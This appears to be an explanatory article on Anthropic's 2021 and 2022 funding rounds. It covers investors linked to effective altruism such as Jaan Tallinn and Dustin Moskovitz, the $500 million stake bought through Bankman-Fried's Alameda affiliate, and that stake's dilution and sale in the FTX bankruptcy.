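# Anthropic's early funding from investors linked to effective altruism, and the FTX stake

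## Anthropic, effective altruism and FTX in 2021

Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, raised its first outside money in two share sales, for $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Most of that $704 million came from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. About $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its court-supervised managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. The same shares would have been worth about $43 billion at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of public trading, in November 2026.

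### A company with a research plan and no product

Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. They started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Seven of the former OpenAI employees count as founders. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

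The new company had its team and their plan to show investors. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and on "scaling laws", which describe how such models improve in a regular way as they grow. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round that May, it said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people can steer and understand. Dario Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". A year later the company had about 40 people and some research results, including some progress in working out how small language models function internally, but it still had no product.

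Anthropic's research was expensive because of the computing it required. Its researchers had found that the abilities of language models can change suddenly as the models get larger, and the company took this as evidence that safety problems need to be studied in large models. That meant training such models or getting access to them, which is why Anthropic wanted its second round for "large-scale experimental infrastructure". Anyone who bought shares in 2021 was funding this research when the company had no date for selling anything. An investor who cared about the research for its own sake had a reason to accept those terms that an ordinary venture fund lacked.

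Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that Delaware law requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific purpose in its certificate of incorporation. In the 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) quotes, that purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

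Unlike a charity, a public benefit corporation sells shares, and its owners can grow rich from them. Its directors have a duty to balance competing interests, which leaves much to their judgement, so it matters who elects them. Anthropic eventually created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company as outside counsel, describes how the trust gains the power over time to elect a majority of the board.

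### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruists compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do, and they tend to favour large problems that few other people work on. Many of them focus on global health, for instance by paying for malaria prevention through charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Another branch, often called "longtermism", gives great weight to the people who will live in the future and so to catastrophes that could cut that future short. These include pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Many in the movement came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. The two groups overlap heavily, but a person can belong to one and not the other.

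The movement also had an idea for raising money, called "earning to give", in which a person takes a better-paid job than they otherwise would and donates much of the extra income to organisations they think highly effective. *Earning to give*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation within the movement, uses the example of Jeff Kaufman, a Google software engineer. An engineer who earns $250,000 a year and gives away half donates $125,000, nearly twice the guide's figure for a nonprofit chief executive's pay at the time.

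Donors of that sort do not fund AI laboratories. The guide also considers a much more ambitious version, trying to become extremely rich in order to give the fortune away, but warns that great wealth tempts people to act unethically to protect it. 80,000 Hours had Bankman-Fried in mind. He founded FTX with the stated goal of earning to give, and the organisation once featured him on the same page. After FTX collapsed, it wrote that it felt ashamed of having promoted him.

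### Why there was so much money in 2021

In July 2021 the same organisation tried to add up the money that donors had committed to the movement's causes. The total in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) was about $46 billion, and two sources made up some 85% of it:

| Source | Committed funds, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 |
| The FTX team | 16.5 |
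| All other donors | 7.1 |

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune through Good Ventures, a foundation, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The fortune had grown with Facebook's share price and the stock-market listing of Asana, Moskovitz's second company. The FTX money was newer, as FTX had not existed in 2015. A private funding round in July 2021 valued FTX at $18 billion, which put Bankman-Fried's wealth at around $16 billion on paper.

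The movement was spending perhaps $420 million a year, or about 1% of this wealth. 80,000 Hours called the gap a "funding overhang", meaning that committed money had grown faster than the number of people who could put it to use. A company that worked on one of the movement's main causes and could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing would naturally attract investment in such a year.

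These figures are rough. Their author said they came mostly off the top of his head and that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. Most of the wealth was in shares that the owners could not sell quickly without crashing the price, and FTX's founders had so far given away only millions a year. The author also warned that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a market crash, and it later lost more than that.

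### Grants and equity

Rich donors can support an AI laboratory with a grant or an equity investment, and the difference affected what happened to the FTX money. A grant is a gift, though it may come with conditions on its use. The funder owns nothing and gains nothing if the recipient becomes valuable. Open Philanthropy made a grant of this kind to OpenAI in 2017. An equity investor buys shares and owns part of the company. The investor can sell those shares to someone else, but may also lose the whole investment.

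Both of Anthropic's first rounds were equity investments rather than grants. An investor may intend to give the profits away, but buying shares does not oblige anyone to donate. The difference also matters in a bankruptcy, because creditors can sell shares that the bankrupt investor still holds but can recover a past grant only by suing the recipient.

### FTX and Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded Alameda Research in October 2017 as a trading firm that specialised in crypto assets. It started with arbitrage, buying an asset where it was cheap and selling it where it was more expensive. In May 2019 they and Nishad Singh opened FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded crypto assets with one another. The two businesses should have been quite separate, because a trading firm risks its owners' money or money it has borrowed, while an exchange looks after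 its customers' money.

Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, however. John J. Ray III, the restructuring specialist who replaced him as chief executive in November 2022, set out the ownership in a sworn statement, *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022). It lists Bankman-Fried as the owner of about 90% of Alameda, 75% of the company behind FTX.com, and about 67% of Clifton Bay Investments, one of several affiliates that held stakes in private companies. FTX had hundreds of outside shareholders, but Alameda's only owners were Bankman-Fried and Wang. Caroline Ellison and Sam Trabucco became Alameda's joint chief executives around October 2021, though according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Bankman-Fried still made the final decisions.

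According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Ellison and Wang, FTX directed some customers to send their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda also had a practically unlimited line of credit at FTX, funded by customers' assets. Its account could go below zero, and it was exempt from the automatic sales that closed other customers' losing positions. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried told FTX's investors that Alameda was a customer like any other. The SEC concluded that there was "no meaningful distinction between FTX customer funds and Alameda's own funds".

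At the end of September 2022, Clifton Bay, one of the investment affiliates, had assets of about $1.52 billion and debts of almost exactly the same amount, including $1.4 billion owed to an Alameda company. Ray had no confidence in these unaudited accounts, which date from Bankman-Fried's time in charge. But if they are even roughly right, Clifton Bay was investing almost entirely with Alameda's money.

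In November 2022, a run on deposits exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion in FTX's customer accounts (Grigera Naón 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). FTX, Alameda and their affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Investors and lenders lost about $3 billion more, according to the judge's figures (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

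### How share rounds and dilution work

A young company usually raises money in rounds, creating new shares in each one and selling them to outside investors at an agreed price. The first large round is normally called the Series A, the next the Series B, and so on. FTX raised about $8 million in a Series A in 2019 and about $1 billion in a Series B that closed in July 2021.

Investors in such rounds usually receive preferred stock. A contract sets the rights of these shares, which often include payment before other shareholders if the company is wound up. Holders can usually convert them into common stock, the kind that founders and employees own. Some shares are non-voting, which means they carry the same sort of claim on the company's value, but their holders cannot vote for directors or on most other stockholder decisions.

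Suppose an investor holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, or 10%. The company then raises $25 million by selling 25 new shares to other people at $1 million each. There are now 125 shares, so at that price the company is worth $125 million. This is called the post-money valuation because it includes the new money. The investor still has 10 shares, but they now make up 8% of the company.

The fall from 10% to 8% is dilution. It costs the investor a fifth of their percentage and, at the price of the round, no money at all: 10 shares at $1 million each are worth $10 million before the sale and after it. In general,

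new percentage = old percentage × (1 − new money ÷ post-money valuation)

which here is 10% × (1 − 25 ÷ 125) = 8%. Each further round multiplies the result again. If the next one also sells a fifth of the enlarged company, the investor drops to 6.4%.

A stock split also increases the number of shares, but it doesn't change the percentage each investor owns. If the company exchanges every share for five, the investor has 50 shares out of 625, each worth a fifth as much, and still owns 8%.

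Grigera Naón puts FTX's stake in Anthropic at 13.5% at the time of purchase and notes that later funding rounds diluted it. Multiplying 13.5% by a later valuation of Anthropic would therefore overstate the stake's value.

### What "linked to effective altruism" means

Much of the argument over Anthropic's early money depends on how loosely people use the phrase "linked to effective altruism." Effective altruism is a movement, with no central treasury that could have bought shares. The $46 billion in the 2021 estimate belonged to particular people and foundations, each free to spend it as they chose. The phrase therefore describes individual investors, some of whom are more closely linked to the movement than others.

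The investors most closely tied to effective altruism described themselves as part of the movement or said that they were building their careers around its ideas. Bankman-Fried was one of them. The next group is large donors to the movement's causes, whatever they call themselves. Moskovitz is the obvious example, since 80,000 Hours assumed that 90% of his wealth would go to such causes. The last group is co-investors who bought shares in the same rounds but have no known tie to effective altruism. Their money is part of the $704 million, but counting it as the movement's would be a mistake.

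These groups are hard to separate. For its own estimate, 80,000 Hours left out Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, as a sympathiser who had made a donation but no commitment. It also left out Bill Gates, although he funds much that effective altruists would endorse. An investor's tie to the movement in 2021 is also weak evidence about that person's views five years later, because people change their minds. 80,000 Hours assumed that 80% of the donors who had signed a public pledge to give away part of their income would drop out.

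## The 2021 Series A and its investors

Anthropic announced the $124 million round on 28 May 2021, less than four months after it registered in California. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Anthropic also named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt as participants, and referred to the rest as "others". Waters and Kruppa (2021) called the amount a record in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*.

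Besides its computing-heavy research, Anthropic wanted to build prototypes, develop tools for interpreting large models, and find ways to incorporate human feedback into them. It was hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff. Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. The investors almost certainly knew that the company whose safety research they were funding also meant to build more capable AI.

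### The price and the terms

Anthropic published no valuation. The best public figures are in Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the documents that companies file with the state and amend when they create new kinds of stock. For the Series A it lists 48,574,420 shares at $2.57 each, $124.62 million in all, and a post-money valuation of $623.11 million. The new investors' part of the company was then

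124.62 ÷ 623.11 = 20.0%

A certificate gives the number of shares a company may issue, which can differ from the number it has issued, so the valuation is still an estimate. It also gives the new investors a suspiciously neat fifth of the company. Perhaps the two sides agreed on that fraction, or Forge filled a gap in the record with a round number. A lower valuation of $550 million also circulates, which would put the new investors' stake nearer 23%. At either valuation, the founders, employees and any other holders kept more than three-quarters of the company.

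The investors got standard preferred stock. If another company bought Anthropic, they could either take back the $2.57 they had paid for each share before common stockholders received anything, or convert each share into one common share and take a proportional part of the price. In a $300 million sale soon after the round, they would have taken back their $125 million, because converting would have given them a fifth of the price, or $60 million. In a $1 billion sale, they would have converted and received $200 million. The two options are worth the same at a sale price of about $623 million, the valuation of the round. The shares also carry a 6% dividend, but the company doesn't have to make up for years in which it pays none.

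Forge lists the same financial terms for every later series, including those that Amazon, Google and large investment funds bought. So the 2021 investors don't seem to have accepted worse terms out of charity. If their investment was altruistic, that was because of the company they chose and what they planned to do with the gains.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. He was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The meeting features in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, an interview from April 2023. Through MIRI, Tallinn met many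 AI researchers, including Dario Amodei.

He later co-founded two organisations that work on catastrophic risks, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the Manifold podcast's biography of him. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. Semafor describes him as a believer in effective altruism, though he has focused his giving and investing on AI risk for longer than most people in the movement have worked on it.

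Tallinn had earlier offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but he ultimately put no money in. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately. He told Semafor that he liked the idea of a laboratory focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", since one more competitor could speed everyone up.

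The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price and often joins the board. Tallinn led the Series A but didn't take a seat. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join the board instead. Muehlhauser was a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaker. Tallinn wanted someone he trusted to represent his and the movement's concerns in the company's decisions, which the shares alone would not have guaranteed.

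### The other named investors

Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, was the largest donor to effective altruism's causes. Anthropic listed him personally as an investor, not Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy, so the purchase was a personal investment, unlike Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Tallinn has since said that his policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz has in practice done something similar.

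The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit funder concerned with long-term risks, including those from AI, was the only organisation among the investors Anthropic named in 2021. It invested again the following year. It later took the name Polaris Ventures, as Leo and Pablo note in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on Anthropic. Readers of later investor lists may mistake it for a venture capital firm because of the new name. As a nonprofit, it has no owners to collect its profits, so any gain on its shares stays available for its stated purposes.

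McClave's identity is still unclear. AI Business placed him at a company called Infotech, while another account places him at Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had worked. Anthropic gave no affiliation for him in 2021, or in 2022 when it listed "Jim McClave" among the investors in that year's round. Forge lists both a James and a Jim McClave in the Series A, as though they were two people. StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Anthropic raising $120M in May 2021* lists only "Jim McClave, Ph.D."

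James and Jim are very probably the same investor, but a nickname and a doctorate don't show where he worked, and a reporter looking up the name could easily have found the wrong man. In 2022 he invested alongside Bankman-Fried and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, which would fit with a job at Jane Street but is only circumstantial evidence of one. Even a confirmed job there would not show that he was an effective altruist, since plenty of people at Jane Street had no interest in the movement.

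Schmidt is the clearest case of an investor from outside effective altruism. He was Google's chief executive for a decade, his money came from Google shares, and he has no known tie to the movement. He could have invested for commercial reasons, since several of Anthropic's researchers had worked on GPT-3 and a technology investor might have wanted a share of whatever they built next. Forge also lists Innovation Endeavors, a venture firm Schmidt co-founded, so some of his money may have come through it.

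Three of the five named investors had clear ties to effective altruism or to its work on AI risk. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor contributed, so outsiders can't calculate the three's share of the $124 million. They probably provided most of it, because lead investors usually invest the most. Whatever their share, most of Anthropic's first $704 million came from people connected to effective altruism, since FTX's $500 million alone was 71% of that total.

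### What a venture round would have looked like

Tallinn and Moskovitz were investing their own fortunes, so they could wait as long as they liked for a return. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. They raise a fund from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families, typically for about ten years, and have to return the money with a profit by the end. They therefore need the companies they invest in to go public or find a buyer, and a firm that leads a Series A will usually want a board seat to push for this.

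None of the five investors that Anthropic announced is a venture firm, although one or two venture firms would normally lead the Series A of a promising software company. Forge's list for the much larger Series E of March 2025 includes the venture firms Lightspeed, Bessemer, General Catalyst and Menlo, along with the fund manager Fidelity and the investment arms of Cisco and Salesforce.

Some venture firms may have been among the "others". Forge's list of Series A investors has 18 entries, including Boldstart Ventures, SOSV and the start-up programme Y Combinator. But the list is hard to trust, because it counts McClave twice and includes Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate technology investor that would be a strange backer for an AI laboratory. StartupIntros repeats some of the less familiar names, but the two databases could easily share the same mistakes.

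Tallinn thinks Anthropic could have raised the money from venture firms instead. He has said that well-known AI founders have no trouble finding investors, and that without him Anthropic would probably have had venture money from the start, as other OpenAI offshoots did, perhaps at a better valuation. His impression was that the founders did not want venture firms' profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy.

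The founders' time at OpenAI makes this believable. Waters and Kruppa traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion, which had set research against commercial interests. People who had left over that were unlikely to go straight to another investor with the same demands. Amodei said he was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission". The choice of investors supports his statement, though chief executives say similar things about most investors.

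### The case for investing

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". Anthropic was going to sell about a fifth of the company whoever the buyers were, so each share Tallinn bought was one an ordinary fund could not own. He would not push the company to release a product early or drop unprofitable research.

The investors' concern about AI risk mattered somewhat more because of the company's legal form. AI Business notes that a Delaware public benefit corporation must tell its stockholders every other year that it is working for the public benefit, but that nobody audits or certifies the report. The report does little if stockholders don't care what it says, but owners who cared about AI risk might have read it.

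A little evidence suggests that Anthropic used its freedom. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. He was praising a company he had invested in, and the founders might have waited regardless of who owned the shares. Still, a fund that had to return its investors' money within ten years would have had a strong reason to object to the delay.

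Patient investors could protect Anthropic only while their money covered its costs. By October 2026 the company had raised $118.15 billion by Forge's count, of which the Series A was about 0.1%. No group of altruistic donors could have supplied the rest. The early investors may have shaped the company's first years, when it was choosing its research and staff, but they could not keep out less patient investors later.

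Tallinn has also given a reason for investing that is unrelated to influencing the company. Shares in an AI laboratory rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks AI safety will most need donations. The investment would therefore make him richer when his money was most useful. He accepts that shares in a private company are hard to sell, which weakens the argument. If dangerous AI arrived within a few years, he might not be able to sell the shares in time to use the profits.

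### The argument that it speeds up the race

Tallinn himself, however, worried in 2021 that a new laboratory with some of OpenAI's best people would train powerful models of its own and give its rivals another reason to hurry. Critics in and around the effective altruism community have added that the movement's support could speed up the work that worried safety researchers, because it gave Anthropic not only money but also a reputation for safety among people who feared AI. In their view, some of those people went to work there on making models more capable, which they would have refused to do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

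Supporters reply that someone was going to build these systems anyway, and that a careful laboratory at the frontier can study the most powerful models and set standards that others feel pressure to match. One researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 has defended the choice by arguing that commercial success can be part of a safety strategy. The disagreement is partly about whether other companies would copy a careful competitor's safety practices or only notice that it has caught up.

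Tallinn and Moskovitz's responsibility also depends heavily on what would have happened without their investment. If venture firms would have funded Anthropic anyway, the two did little to speed up the AI race, but they can't take much credit for the company's existence either. In that case, they changed who owned the shares, how hard the owners pressed the company, and where the profits would go. If Anthropic needed their money, they bear more responsibility for both its safety research and the extra competition. It would be inconsistent to credit them with the research while saying the competition would have happened anyway.

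One critic who put the race argument to Tallinn first suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz, but then accepted that venture investors could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. That seems right, given how much the founders' experience was worth by 2021, and it weakens the charge that these two investors made the company possible. It does not address the point about reputation, and Tallinn thinks that having investors with the same concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, although he isn't sure.

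### Tallinn's doubts

By April 2023 Tallinn no longer believed in his original strategy, telling Semafor that "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute, which he had helped to found, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. The request was fairly modest and Tallinn had led Anthropic's first round, but his stake evidently gave him little say over how fast the company moved.

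He still called Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". But he was not sure that the company or anyone else should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers, including Anthropic, could use to train new models.

More recently, Tallinn has defended the investment in more measured terms. He does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allows that a difference may still emerge. He also concedes that his critics have a fair point if they are judging a general policy instead of a single investment. Each investor can truthfully say that the laboratory would find the money elsewhere, but if every worried investor reasons this way, together they supply a good part of the money.

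Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger, and he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn had also hesitated to signal approval, and had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky at about that time.

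Dai gave up a large return, since Anthropic sold shares in May 2026 at $589.01, about 230 times the Series A price. When someone asked whether he regretted it, given how much good the money could have done, he said no. He finds it hard to identify people and projects he can trust not to do more harm than good, and he regrets some of his past attempts to direct money to others. His answer casts doubt on the second half of Tallinn's policy, which is to spend the proceeds on AI safety. That spending makes up for the risks of investing only if the donations do more good than the investment did harm.

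## The $500 million from FTX and Alameda in the Series B

On 29 April 2022, Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million in its Series B, nearly five times as much as in its Series A. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. Anthropic also named Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as participants. As in 2021, it did not publish how much each investor paid. Records from FTX's bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried's criminal trial give his part as $500 million, or 86% of the round, which leaves at most $80 million for everyone else.

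### The other investors

Ellison was joint chief executive of Alameda. *Behind the scenes of week 2 of Sam Bankman-Fried's trial* (Mathews, 2023) also describes her as Bankman-Fried's ex-girlfriend. She and Bankman-Fried had both worked at Jane Street before FTX existed, according to the crypto news site Unchained (2024). Singh, a co-founder of FTX, ran its engineering. After FTX collapsed, Ellison and Singh pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried.

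Three of the six named investors came from Bankman-Fried's companies. Ellison and Singh probably invested on top of the $500 million, since that sum came from a single company account. If so, people at FTX and Alameda supplied somewhat more than 86% of the round.

It is less clear whose money Ellison and Singh were spending. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who traced FTX's money for the prosecutors, testified that Singh made a $1 million political donation from his personal bank account after receiving the same amount from an Alameda account that day. A transcript of this testimony is attached to *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), in which FTX customers objected to the sale of the Anthropic shares. The donation doesn't show how Singh paid for his own Anthropic shares, but it is a reason not to assume that he used his savings.

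McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had all bought shares in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, whom Anthropic had named as investors in that round, are not on the 2022 list. They may still have taken part, because Anthropic wrote only that the round "included" the participants it named. The list has no venture capital firms, and a year after the Series A, Anthropic was still raising almost all its money from individuals, a nonprofit and one crypto billionaire's companies.

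### Which company held the shares

News reports name FTX, Alameda or Clifton Bay as the buyer, but the last two names can refer to the same company. Clifton Bay Investments, the seller in the *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) for the first sale of the shares out of bankruptcy, is a Delaware company "formerly known as Alameda Research Ventures LLC". Alameda Research Ventures was separate from the trading firm Alameda Research, though Bankman-Fried controlled both.

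Easton told the jury about an internal message in which Bankman-Fried wrote that they had to wire $500 million to Anthropic and that the money should come from an Alameda Research Ventures bank account. Easton then traced a transfer of exactly that amount to accounts that held FTX customers' deposits.

The statement "Alameda bought the shares" is correct if "Alameda" means Alameda Research Ventures. In "FTX bought the shares", "FTX" is common shorthand for the whole group. Unchained calls Clifton Bay an FTX subsidiary, which is misleading because Bankman-Fried himself owned about 67% of it. When Ray described the group's structure, he placed Clifton Bay outside the exchange, among the companies that made and managed private investments.

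FTX's outside shareholders had bought shares in the exchange, not in Clifton Bay. If FTX had survived, a gain on Anthropic would have gone first towards Clifton Bay's debts, and most of the rest would have belonged to Bankman-Fried.

Anthropic shares made up about a third of Clifton Bay's assets in September 2022, if its accounts for that month listed them at the price it had paid.

### When the money moved

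The best guess for the date of the purchase is October 2021, about six months before the announcement. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* and Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026) both give that month. Grigera Naón, summarising a November 2026 *New York Times* interview with Bankman-Fried, gives the date as "late 2021". Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* instead puts the purchase in April 2022, probably because Anthropic announced it then.

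A bank record would settle the question. The jury saw the message about the $500 million and a chart that traced the payment, but the prosecutor did not ask Easton to read out the date of the wire. He did ask for the dates of an investment in the venture firm K5, whose terms were dated 6 March 2022 and whose payment went out on 14 April. The case for October therefore rests on press reports, some of which may have copied one another.

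An autumn payment is compatible with a spring announcement. Companies choose when to publicise a round, and a large round can close in stages, with the lead investor paying first and others joining over the following months. That may have happened here.

If Bankman-Fried paid in October, he committed $500 million to Anthropic less than five months after it announced its first round, and around the time that Ellison became joint head of Alameda. Anthropic would then have had most of the money for half a year before telling the public. FTX's money may already have helped pay for some of the research that Anthropic described in April 2022.

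The timing was lucky for Anthropic. Huxiu notes that the company got the money before crypto prices slumped in 2022, and doubts that the payment would have arrived if the deal had come much later.

### The number of shares and their price

Clifton Bay held 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock, according to bankruptcy documents that Huxiu cites, and they originally made up 13.56% of Anthropic. Grigera Naón has 13.5%, from the *Times*. These numbers are enough to work out the price and what it implied about the whole company:

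$500,000,000 ÷ 44,539,240 = $11.23 per share

$500,000,000 ÷ 0.1356 = $3.69 billion

The second result is a post-money valuation. At that valuation, the full $580 million bought 15.7% of the company, if everyone in the round paid the same price.

| | Series A | Clifton Bay's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | $124.6 million | $500 million |
| Shares | 48,574,420 | 44,539,240 |
| Price per share | $2.57 | $11.23 |
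| Part of the company | 20% | 13.56% |
| Implied valuation | $623 million | $3.69 billion |

Clifton Bay paid four times as much as all the Series A investors together and received fewer shares.

The figures come from different sources but roughly agree. If 44.5 million shares were 13.56% of Anthropic, the company had about 328 million shares in all. Forge's numbers for the Series A imply about 243 million shares after that round, and $580 million at $11.23 a share adds nearly 52 million, which makes 295 million. The other 33 million could easily be shares that Anthropic had set aside for its staff, since it was hiring quickly and companies usually count such shares in the total. Forge's valuation for the Series A is an estimate and could also be somewhat too high or too low. The gap is only about a tenth of the total, so the 13.56% and the share count are probably about right.

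The price per share had risen more than fourfold since the Series A. Anthropic had done a lot of work by then but still had nothing to sell, and its $3.69 billion valuation was more than $90 million for each of its roughly 40 employees. An investor who cared mainly about revenue would have struggled to justify that price.

Bankman-Fried may have been willing to pay more than anyone else. As lead investor he probably negotiated the price, and he bought nearly all the shares himself. But three investors who had known the company since its first round bought again, presumably at the same price. That is some evidence that well-informed people didn't find the price absurd at the time, although these investors were risking far less money than he was.

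### From 13.56% to 7.84%

Many articles give FTX's stake as 8%, and some wrongly treat that as the share the $500 million originally bought. Unchained did so in March 2024, and an investor whose post it reproduced calculated from the 8% that Anthropic had been worth about $6.3 billion when Bankman-Fried invested. That is about 70% more than the $3.69 billion that the original stake implies.

The lower figure, 7.84% of Anthropic as of January 2024, comes from the bankruptcy managers' request to sell the shares, according to *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024). Headline writers rounded it up to 8%. Both percentages can be right because they describe the same shares more than two years apart.

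Clifton Bay Investments sold none of its holding between the purchase and January 2024, so the fall in its percentage was all dilution. In its contract with the 2024 buyers, it promised that it had not sold, converted or exchanged the shares they were getting. For 44.5 million shares to make up only 7.84%, Anthropic must have had about 568 million shares by January 2024, 73% more than the 328 million at the time of the purchase.

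Much of the dilution presumably came from new investors. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that in the autumn of 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google up to $2 billion, on top of an earlier Google investment. Some of that money had yet to arrive by January, so it is hard to say how much each deal had diluted Clifton Bay by then. New shares for employees would also have reduced Clifton Bay's percentage.

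The stake had nevertheless become more valuable. The Block estimated it at around $1.4 billion, based on a reported valuation of $18 billion from December 2023. Anthropic's valuation had risen almost fivefold while Clifton Bay's percentage had fallen by about two-fifths, so each share was worth about 2.8 times what Bankman-Fried had paid. Multiplying $18 billion by the original 13.56% would give $2.4 billion, which overestimates the stake by about $1 billion.

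### How Bankman-Fried and Amodei met

According to Grigera Naón's summary of the *Times*'s interview with Bankman-Fried, mutual acquaintances introduced him to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The two moved in the same technology circles, and both worried about the risks of powerful AI. Grigera Naón gives these connections as part of the reason for Bankman-Fried's interest in the company. Huxiu puts more weight on effective altruism and presents him as the most prominent member of the movement to back Anthropic, following Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments in the Series A.

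The two explanations may overlap, since the mutual acquaintances could easily have been effective altruists. But the *Times*, at least as summarized, does not identify the acquaintances or say that the movement arranged the deal.

### Why Bankman-Fried invested

Buying shares in Anthropic fitted both Bankman-Fried's stated plan of earning to give and his concern about AI risk. He could pay for safety research now and still hope to have more to donate later. The $500 million purchase was larger than the effective altruism movement's estimated annual spending of $420 million.

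Bankman-Fried's other investments make it harder to treat the one in Anthropic as a special act of altruism. *FTX Failure*, a set of slides by Easton for a conference of accountants, shows where the dollars that FTX owed its customers in June 2022 had gone. Genesis Digital, a bitcoin-mining company, had received $1.2 billion, K5 $600 million, and Anthropic $500 million. Dave, which runs a banking app, had received $100 million, and the trading firm Modulo $50 million. Another $1.4 billion had gone to other ventures. Most of the large investments had no obvious connection to AI safety.

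The same slides list $19 million for the FTX Foundation, the group's charitable arm. Anthropic got about 26 times as much from those accounts. The slides cover only part of the group's spending, so the $19 million doesn't measure everything Bankman-Fried gave away.

In 2023, Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to tell the jury how much the Anthropic shares had gained in value, Blockworks reported, because they thought the gain showed that Alameda's investment strategy worked. They were answering prosecutors who had portrayed that strategy as reckless, so their argument is a poor guide to what he was thinking in 2021. His frustration at the bankruptcy managers' decision to sell the shares, which he expressed to the *Times* in 2026, is also a poor guide, because the shares' rise in value was well known by then.

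He probably had both motives. Someone who plans to donate his profits doesn't have to choose between a company he expects to do good and one he expects to make him rich, and Anthropic could look like both. It is therefore hard to tell from the purchase alone how much the safety research mattered to him. He might have bought the shares even without it, as another investment in a promising technology.

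### Why Anthropic took the money

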